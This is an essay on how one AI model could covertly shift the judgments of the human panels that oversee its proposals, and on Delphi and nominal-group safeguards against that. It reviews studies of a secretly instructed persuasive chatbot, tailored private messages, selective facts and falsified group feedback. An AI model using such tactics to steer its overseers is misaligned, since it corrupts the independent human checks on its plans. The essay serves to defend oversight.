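In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five, and four others with a neutral chatbot.

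The table shows the average ratings of the 26 participants who had given both high and low ratings and came back two weeks later.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts first rated below five | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Acts first rated above five | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Gap | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The gap between the high and low ratings nearly halved, while the midpoint between them rose by only half a point. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled out one explanation for the narrowing, that extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people repeat them. Ratings of the acts participants discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

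Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so overseers who say that an AI did not influence them may be sincere but wrong. The study was small, though, and the gap is between the same people's ratings of different acts, not between different people's ratings of one act, so it only suggests what might happen on a panel. If a chatbot with the same instructions talked separately to overseers who disagreed about whether a plan was fair, their ratings would probably converge before they saw any feedback, and a facilitator could easily mistake this for independent agreement.

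People's ideas can also become more alike without any attempt to persuade them. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, describes a reanalysis by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved individual ideas, but in 37 of 45 comparisons the ideas of people who used it were significantly less varied than those of people who used other methods. When participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, all the ideas from people working without AI were unique, compared with 6% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT. Several people who had never met chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

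This matters most for the nominal group technique, whose silent stage is supposed to produce a varied list. Suppose each of seven overseers has a 20% chance of spotting a particular flaw in a plan. If they work independently, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them will find it. Now suppose they all ask the same AI for possible flaws, and this doubles each overseer's chance to 40% but means they either all find the flaw or all miss it. The panel's chance of finding the flaw then falls from 79% to 40%, even though each overseer is more likely to find it.

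Real overseers would not produce identical lists, and some of the similarity in the experiments came from participants typing similar prompts. Inventing a toy also has no correct answer, so the experiments measured how much ideas varied, not whether they were wrong. Several overseers might name the same flaw because it is the most serious one.

### Correlated errors with and without AI advice

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, directly measured how forecasting errors correlate between AI models rather than people. Spiro asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, to forecast 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers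 the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

This way of measuring errors can exaggerate how much forecasters share the same mistakes. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin tosses, and their probabilities for heads vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors still correlate at 0.86, because both forecasts are usually too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails. Unpredictable outcomes must account for some of the models' 0.77 correlation in the same way. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the human correlations were calculated the same way on similar questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault.

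Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions with Metaculus community forecasts from both before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and after the start of February 2023. The community's forecasts tended to move towards the models', but they were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the community moved 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between their forecasts. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them, so the estimate was not significantly different from zero.

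The study is weak evidence that people resist an AI's errors. It had only 23% power, so it would miss an effect of the estimated size about three times in four. Spiro calculates that a proper test would need about 500 questions. ChatGPT was only two months old at the start of the later period, and the models in the comparison came out after that. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy an AI, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models' forecasts.

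The community forecast is a single combined figure for each question, so it can't show whether individual forecasters' errors became more correlated. Spiro also found no significant change in the variance of the community's forecasts, but this was variance across questions, not among forecasters on the same question.

People and AIs can share errors without contact. Before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus community tended to be biased on the same kinds of question as the models. On technology, for example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. Spiro attributes this to the models learning existing human biases from their training data. The biases were strongly correlated (0.87), but across only five categories of question, and the correlation disappeared in the later data for reasons Spiro could not determine.

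Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide firmer evidence from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. They looked at cases where a person who had not seen the AI's answer disagreed with it, and checked which side a second unaided person took. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. People therefore tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, probably because those cases were difficult or misleading for everyone. Researchers who find correlated errors among people who have used an AI need to compare them with people who haven't, or they may attribute to the AI a correlation caused by difficult questions.

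### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Bad AI advice can make many more people wrong at once. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the AI in the study nearly always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer any of them. In one experiment with 310 people, those without access to AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for AI advice.

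Across the three later experiments, participants who had no financial incentive to be accurate were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The advice affected people even when they didn't seek it. When it appeared automatically, only 1% of answers were "I don't know" or the equivalent, compared with 35% without AI.

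Wrong answers rose by more than the fall in accuracy suggests, because people who would have declined to answer without AI gave an answer with it. In the fourth of the five experiments, among participants with nothing at stake, about 40% of answers were wrong without AI and 87% with it. If five people had those error rates and their errors were otherwise independent, all five would be wrong 1% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it. They might not all give the same wrong answer, but when overseers can only accept or refuse a plan, there is only one wrong answer.

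Average confidence helped Dalkey predict which of a group's answers were accurate, but it would have misled a facilitator here. In the film experiment that measured confidence, participants with nothing at stake were more than twice as confident with access to AI as without it, but only about a third as likely to be right. The loss of "I don't know" answers also matters, because when three of a panel's seven members decline to answer, the facilitator has a clear warning that the panel doesn't know enough about the question.

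Participants with access to AI did somewhat better when they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They asked for its advice less often and were right 14% to 17% of the time, but they still rarely declined to answer (at most 8% of the time). Overseers may be more careful, because they have more at stake than 10 cents and know that their job is to check the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not test what happens when the AI is usually right.

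People don't always defer to an AI. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI gave them wrong advice. They also kept their own answer most of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right. One likely reason they deferred less than people did on the film questions is that they had an opinion of their own to defend, whereas many of the film questions were about things people had never noticed. If so, a panel is most vulnerable to a shared AI when none of its members knows much about the subject, which is also when an organisation is most likely to want an AI's help.

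### The missing measurement

None of these experiments had an AI address the members of a panel separately before a Delphi or nominal group exercise. The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest. In it, people read a debate between two AIs and then voted or held a discussion. In another part, each participant questioned a single AI that argued for a right or wrong answer. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while the accuracy of people who read a debate and answered alone rose from 41% to 58%. The single-AI result is hard to interpret because average accuracy would stay the same if participants ignored the AI or if they followed it to right and wrong answers equally often. In the second case, their errors could be highly correlated.

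The votes weakly suggest that participants' errors were correlated. Participants who had read a debate were right about 61% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 67% of the time, but the group votes were right only 62.5% of the time. A gap that small could be due to chance, or it could arise because some questions were harder for everyone, with or without an AI.

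To measure what an AI adds, researchers could take several dozen past proposals whose results are known and have an AI argue for the right verdict on some and the wrong one on others. They would randomly assign people to panels with different kinds of contact with the AI:

| Contact with the AI | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None | How far people's errors are correlated anyway |
| Everyone reads the same case | The effect of a shared argument |
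| Each person reads a different argument for the same verdict | Whether varied reasons mean more independent errors |
| Each person talks to the AI alone | The effect of private persuasion |

Everyone would submit a private rating before any feedback or discussion. The researchers could then calculate the average shift and the spread of ratings on each proposal, and the correlation between panel members' errors across proposals. The panels would then complete a Delphi or nominal group exercise and rate the proposals again, which would show whether the procedure reduced or increased the correlation.

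Such a study would need many proposals as well as many people. Marcoccia and colleagues asked each person six questions, and Teng and colleagues had each person discuss four acts with the persuasive chatbot. Both numbers are far too small to estimate how two people's errors vary together. Even with 40 proposals, the estimated correlation for one pair of people would have a standard error of about 0.16 if their true correlation was zero. Averaging over many pairs would reduce the error, but only up to a point, because one unusual proposal could shift the estimate for every pair that read it.

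If the correlation between overseers' errors rose from 0.1 without the AI to 0.3 after private conversations with it, a panel of seven would go from the equivalent of 4.4 independent judges to 2.5. If the correlation stayed at 0.1, keeping overseers apart would preserve most of their initial independence. If errors were as correlated when panel members read different arguments as when they all read the same one, an official could no longer treat a variety of reasons as a sign that the overseers had judged independently.

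## Which changes to the procedures could limit correlated persuasion?

Six changes to Delphi and the nominal group technique might make it harder for one AI to shift every overseer's judgment in the same direction, or easier to notice when it has. No experiment has tested any of them on a panel judging an AI's proposal. The evidence comes from Delphi exercises, voting theory and experiments on AI advice, so applying it to overseers is an inference.

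### Recording judgments before any contact with the AI

Overseers on an ordinary Delphi panel submit their first ratings after reading a briefing, which an AI may have written. The facilitator could instead hand out a short, human-written description of the proposal, along with its source documents. The overseers would privately record their ratings and reasons before seeing the AI's case.

The organisation could then compare later ratings with the earlier ones. In the first water-testing example, the facilitator couldn't detect the mistaken argument that added 15 points to every rating. With earlier ratings on file, the facilitator would see that seven people had raised their ratings by 15 points after reading the same text. The organisation would then know that the panel's verdict depended on that argument and could have someone check whether it was sound.

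Recording an answer first doesn't stop people from switching to an AI's answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to make predictions from short profiles: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Everyone recorded an answer, read AI advice, and answered again. When people with a single AI adviser disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 54% of the time on income, 33% on reoffending and 43% on dating. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so made people more resistant to the advice. The main benefit for an organisation is probably having a record of what people thought before they saw the advice.

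That record is of little use if the overseers know almost nothing about the subject, because their first ratings will be close to guesses. The AI may also have influenced them earlier than the organisation realises. If it designed the plan, it chose which options to leave out, and if it selected the supporting documents, a briefing written by a person won't undo that selection. An overseer may also have asked the same AI about water sensors the week before.

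### Giving everyone the same message

An AI that talks to overseers separately, before their first ratings or between rounds, can tell them different things. Theory suggests that coordinated private messages can be much more dangerous than public ones, at least to voters with their own information. The organisation could therefore limit the AI to one written case and have it answer questions in a log that every overseer can read. Brown's "resource analyst" similarly passed each answer to the whole Delphi panel.

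Alternatively, the organisation could let overseers talk to the AI privately and circulate all the transcripts before the last round. Each overseer could question the AI about a different part of the plan, and the panel would have a chance to notice any contradictory promises the AI had made.

But pooling transcripts creates a lot of reading. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so seven transcripts could contain about 260. Busy overseers would want a summary, and whoever wrote it could steer the panel by leaving claims out. A list of the claims the AI made to some overseers but not others would be shorter and easier to check against the transcripts.

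Pooling also spreads the AI's arguments, so a false claim made to one overseer reaches all seven. The facilitator should therefore collect a private rating from each overseer after the conversations and before anyone sees the transcripts. If the AI can anticipate the pooling, it may give every overseer the same account, which would leave no contradictions to notice.

This change protects a panel against inconsistency and coordinated private persuasion, but not against a convincing mistake in the written case. The support for it is mostly theoretical, because none of the experiments described so far compared a panel that received private messages with one that pooled them.

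### Keeping some overseers away from the AI's case

Recording early ratings shows whether overseers changed their minds, but they might have done so anyway after more thought. An organisation can measure the AI's influence by choosing some overseers at random to judge the plan without reading the AI's case, then comparing their ratings with those of the rest of the panel. They would get the same description and source documents as everyone else. The AI could still influence the rest of the panel through all the same routes.

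Suppose a city has 12 overseers. Eight read the AI's case for the water-testing plan and rate the plan 62 on average. The other four don't read the case and rate the plan 44 on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the 18-point gap is 15 × √(1/8 + 1/4), or about 9.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect therefore runs from roughly 0 to 36 points, so the gap is only borderline evidence that the AI's case raised the ratings.

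Comparing changes in ratings would give a more precise answer. Suppose all 12 overseers rated the plan before anyone read the AI's case, and then rated it again. If second thoughts alone changed individual ratings with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average changes would be 4.9 points. A difference of 18 points would then be hard to attribute to chance.

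The organisation could also compare the two groups' ratings over many plans. The average gap between them would show whether the AI always oversells. If it oversells half the plans and undersells the rest, the gaps could average out, so the facilitator also has to look at how much the gap varies. If the AI had no effect, chance would give the gap a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. If the AI shifted the eight readers' ratings by an amount that varied between plans with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap's standard deviation would be about 13.6. With 20 plans, a standard statistical test would detect an influence of that size about four times in five. Mistakes that both groups would make without the AI, for example because a plan is confusing, largely cancel out of the gap.

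These calculations don't show which group is right. The four overseers may have given lower ratings because they missed a real advantage that the AI pointed out, so a large gap is a reason to check the claims that persuaded the eight rather than to side with the four. Comparing both groups' ratings of past plans with the known results would show which group is usually closer to the truth.

The comparison also fails if the groups mix too early. Overseers in the same office may discuss the plan over lunch, and the four may hear the AI's best argument from a colleague. The gap would then shrink, and the organisation would underestimate the AI's influence.

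### Keeping the feedback out of the AI's hands

Delphi panellists usually cannot check the feedback they get between rounds. Several researchers have falsified it to see how panellists would respond. Cyphert and Gant reported in 1971 that their panellists rated a statement below average, received false feedback about it, and then rated it above average.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, had 21 members of a transport-planning class rate the importance of nine goals for a hypothetical transport link. After the first round, the researchers altered the distribution of ratings for the goal of keeping costs down, so that its average appeared very different. Some participants moved towards the false average in the second round. After participants saw the real second-round ratings, the third-round distribution was similar to the original, though slightly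 lower, and it stayed lower for the rest of the exercise.

The researchers' figures suggest that the recovery was less complete than this sounds. The distribution changed by the equivalent of eight people's ratings between the first and second rounds, more than for any other goal, but by only three between the second and third. The third-round distribution must therefore still have differed from the first by at least five people's ratings. Those differences were probably small, since the goal's average ratings in the first and fourth rounds were less than 0.3 points apart. But the researchers falsified the feedback only once. An AI that wrote every summary could keep repeating the false figure, and the panel might never recover.

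Knowing the subject doesn't seem to protect people very well against false group feedback. In Tolon (2005), *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, panellists with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes. Most tended to move towards a false group answer, even though they had more than enough expertise to judge for themselves.

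An organisation can prevent this kind of falsification fairly easily by sending out the full list of ratings without names. Each overseer can then check that their own rating is on the list and work out the median. A dishonest summary of reasons is harder to catch, because nobody can check emphasis by arithmetic. With seven overseers, the facilitator could circulate everyone's reasons in their own words.

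Facts in the feedback can also strongly influence panellists. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) found that adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles led panellists to change more answers and made the group significantly more accurate. Telling panellists where their own answers ranked worked no better than showing them the median and quartiles. This is good evidence for giving a panel useful facts between rounds. It also suggests that an AI that chose only facts favouring its plan could shift a panel's answers considerably without saying anything false.

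#### When AI runs the panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used a language model for every role in a Delphi study except setting the question. Five copies of the model played experts, such as a malware engineer and a compliance officer, and another acted as the mediator who summarised their estimates and arguments. Lorenz and Fritz wanted a faster way to estimate risks, since a human Delphi study typically takes three or four months.

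AI panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the average of the other agents as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels made these estimates in a single round, so the result shows that the models contained a good deal of information about the subject, but not that an AI mediator writes fair summaries.

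Lorenz and Fritz used mediation when they repeated a human study of ransomware risks with two panels of personas, each running on a different model. One round of feedback reduced the difference between the estimates of personas on the same model from 2.4 points per task to 0.5. It reduced the difference between the same persona's estimates on different models only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Anyone who saw only one panel's final answers would therefore have thought the estimate much more certain than it was. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty instead.

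In the same exercise, most of the AI panellists shared a mistake. The briefing gave the share of ransomware victims who pay (30%) and the amount those victims pay ($550,000). The question was about the second figure, but four of the five panellists on each model's panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. Comparing the AI panellists with each other would not have revealed the misreading, because most of them had made it. Their estimates stood out because they were below the briefing's figure and disagreed with a human panel's. When the researchers reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability they asked about. This is some evidence for keeping a separate group of human judges for comparison.

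*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) describes a system that kept more people in the process, combining Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with panels of six senior experts. A human facilitator chose which sources the AI could use and checked its material before the panel saw it. The facilitator also judged whether panellists who gave different ratings really disagreed or were just thinking of different circumstances.

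In one test, Gemini and six clinicians answered 20 questions about chronic insomnia, and their answers pointed in the same direction 95% of the time. Neither side saw the other's answers, so persuasion can't explain the agreement. They may have agreed because they drew on the same medical literature. The test didn't measure how much clinicians would change their answers after reading Gemini's.

A facilitator who checks an AI's material can catch invented sources and false figures. The facilitator is less likely to catch a one-sided selection of real sources and accurate figures, because they read the same text as everyone else and may find it just as convincing. An AI that persuaded the facilitator would influence what the whole panel saw. If the panel is reviewing the AI's own proposal, it would be safer to keep that AI and closely related models from writing any of the feedback.

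### Adding other AI advisers

An organisation worried about relying on one AI might ask several for advice. The other AIs could correct a misleading briefing before the first rating, and overseers could also take questions to them between rounds. This works best if the AIs make different mistakes.

Unfortunately, different AI models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

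*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated AI judges' errors were when they picked the better of two responses. Three frontier models, one from each of the GPT, Claude and Grok families, were individually right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

They also made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Suppose two AI judges are each wrong 8% of the time. With independent errors, both would be wrong on 0.64% of questions. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 4.9%, so the second judge would miss about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

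Using models from different companies didn't help much, since frontier models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as models in the Gemini family (0.40). Mixing strong and weak models helped more, because the correlation between a frontier model and a smaller, freely downloadable one was only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five of these smaller models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. However, independent advice is not much use if it is often wrong, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok models by themselves.

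On a second set of questions, about the safety of AI responses, the three frontier models averaged 71% accuracy individually, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. With 300 questions, differences this small could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that a vote among the best models is a reliable check when the questions are hard for all of them.

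These correlations describe ordinary mistakes. If an AI has overlooked a flaw in its plan, a similar AI may well overlook it too, but the second AI has a better chance of finding a flaw that the first noticed and left out of its case, because such a flaw need not be hard to see. Other AI advisers are therefore probably more useful against selective arguments than against errors that all current models tend to make.

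#### How people use advice from several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba gave each participant one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o turned its reasons into plain-language explanations in Japanese. People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%). The difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

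The number of AIs mattered less than whether they agreed. The table shows how often people with three advisers kept a correct answer when most or all of the AIs were wrong.

| Task | All three AIs were wrong | Two AIs were wrong and one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI helped people hold on to correct answers, much as one ally helped Asch's subjects. But it also made them less likely to accept correct advice from the majority. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and Tsuchiya and Baba think such wide disagreement confused people.

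The researchers chose AIs that often gave different answers. Frontier models with strongly correlated errors would more often all give the same wrong answer, which is when people in this experiment most readily gave up correct ones. Adding two more AIs to a panel's briefing could therefore make a shared mistake more convincing.

Asking the second AI to look for flaws might work better than asking for its verdict. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people became more accurate after reading two AIs argue opposite sides, but not after questioning a single AI. A critic assigned to oppose every plan will also attack good ones, so overseers would still have to decide which objections matter.

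People can add variety that AIs lack. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) had 18 language models judge whether news headlines were genuine. The researchers had altered some headlines by swapping the groups mentioned, such as "men" and "women". Averaging the models' answers sometimes made their biases worse, because the models were too similar. Groups that combined people and models were more accurate and less biased than groups of only people or only models. The people in this study had answered without seeing the models' answers. Overseers who consulted an AI first would probably contribute less variety, which is another reason to collect their judgments before they consult one.

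### Treating too little disagreement as a warning

Overseers who judge independently and sometimes make mistakes should disagree fairly often, so a panel that hardly ever disagrees may be under a common influence. Checking how often overseers disagree is a way to detect persuasion after it has happened, whichever route it took.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers should visibly split, meaning that at least two are on each side. Suppose each of seven overseers reaches the right verdict with probability p and the wrong one with probability q = 1 − p. The panel fails to split only if the vote is 7–0 or 6–1 in either direction, so the chance of a split is

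1 − p⁷ − 7p⁶q − q⁷ − 7pq⁶

| Each overseer's chance of being right | Chance of a split |
|---|---|
| 60% | 82% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 90% | 15% |

Suppose the panel has judged 100 plans whose results are now known, and each overseer was right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent and the plans were equally difficult, the panel would have split on about 67 of them, but it split on 35.

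Easy plans could explain part of the shortfall. Suppose each overseer had a 90% chance of being right on half of the plans, which were easy, and a 50% chance on the other half, which were hard. The overseers would still be right 70% of the time overall, but they would split on only 15% of the easy plans and 87.5% of the hard ones, or about 51 of the 100. When overseers agree that an obviously flawed plan will fail, they have probably not influenced each other, and an AI need not have persuaded them.

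After allowing for easy plans, the panel still split about 16 fewer times than expected. Chance alone would usually produce a shortfall of no more than 7. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortfall a "dissent deficit" if the calculation also allows for differences in advisers' accuracy. A dissent deficit is evidence that the overseers' errors are not independent. A panel that always voted unanimously on a third of the plans and independently on the rest would split about 34 times, close to what the city observed.

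The AI, a dominant colleague or the overseers' shared training could each cause a deficit. Comparing the panel's record before and after it began using the AI would help identify which, if the plans were of similar difficulty. The calculation needs many plans with known results. A single near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that the overseers' judgments are correlated, because seven independent overseers who are each right 70% of the time would produce one on a third of plans.

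Persuasion can also succeed without causing a deficit of dissent. An AI that misled only four of the seven overseers would win a majority vote while three people still dissented. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that when AI judges' errors were concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. Some overseers might also object to sound plans just to look independent if they learned that their managers distrusted agreement.

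Treating every split as a failure would be the opposite mistake. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority will almost certainly be right, but at least two advisers will disagree with it 61% of the time.

### A procedure that combines the changes

The following procedure is an untested proposal for an organisation with 12 overseers. It combines the six changes with a discussion, so that an overseer who notices a flaw the others missed can tell them about it. It would be too slow and expensive for routine decisions, and it would still fail if the AI, its critic and the source documents all contained the same mistake.

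1. Before anyone sees the AI's case, the organisation writes down how it will combine the ratings, what result it needs to accept the plan, and when the procedure will end. It chooses four overseers at random who will not see the case at first.
2. A human facilitator with no stake in the plan writes a short description of it and gathers the source documents. All 12 overseers read these and privately record a rating, their reasons and their confidence. They may also answer "I don't know".
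3. The other eight overseers read the AI's written case and a critique by a model from a different family. They put any questions to the AI in a log that all eight can read. The four spend the same time on the source documents.
4. All 12 privately rate the plan again. The facilitator compares how far the two groups have moved. If the eight have moved much further, someone outside the panel checks the claims that they give as their reasons.
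5. The facilitator sends all 12 overseers the AI's case, the critique, the question log and the results of any checks. They also get a list of everyone's ratings without names, and everyone's reasons in their own words. No AI edits or summarises this material.
6. The overseers meet. Each in turn reports the most serious flaw they have found, and they discuss the flaws without trying to agree on a verdict.
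7. Everyone gives a final private rating. The organisation applies the rule it wrote down at the start, and reports the remaining objections and how the ratings changed at each step.
8. Once the results of enough plans are known, the organisation calculates the overseers' error correlation and looks for a dissent deficit. It uses the first, second and final ratings separately, to find out at which step their errors began to move together.
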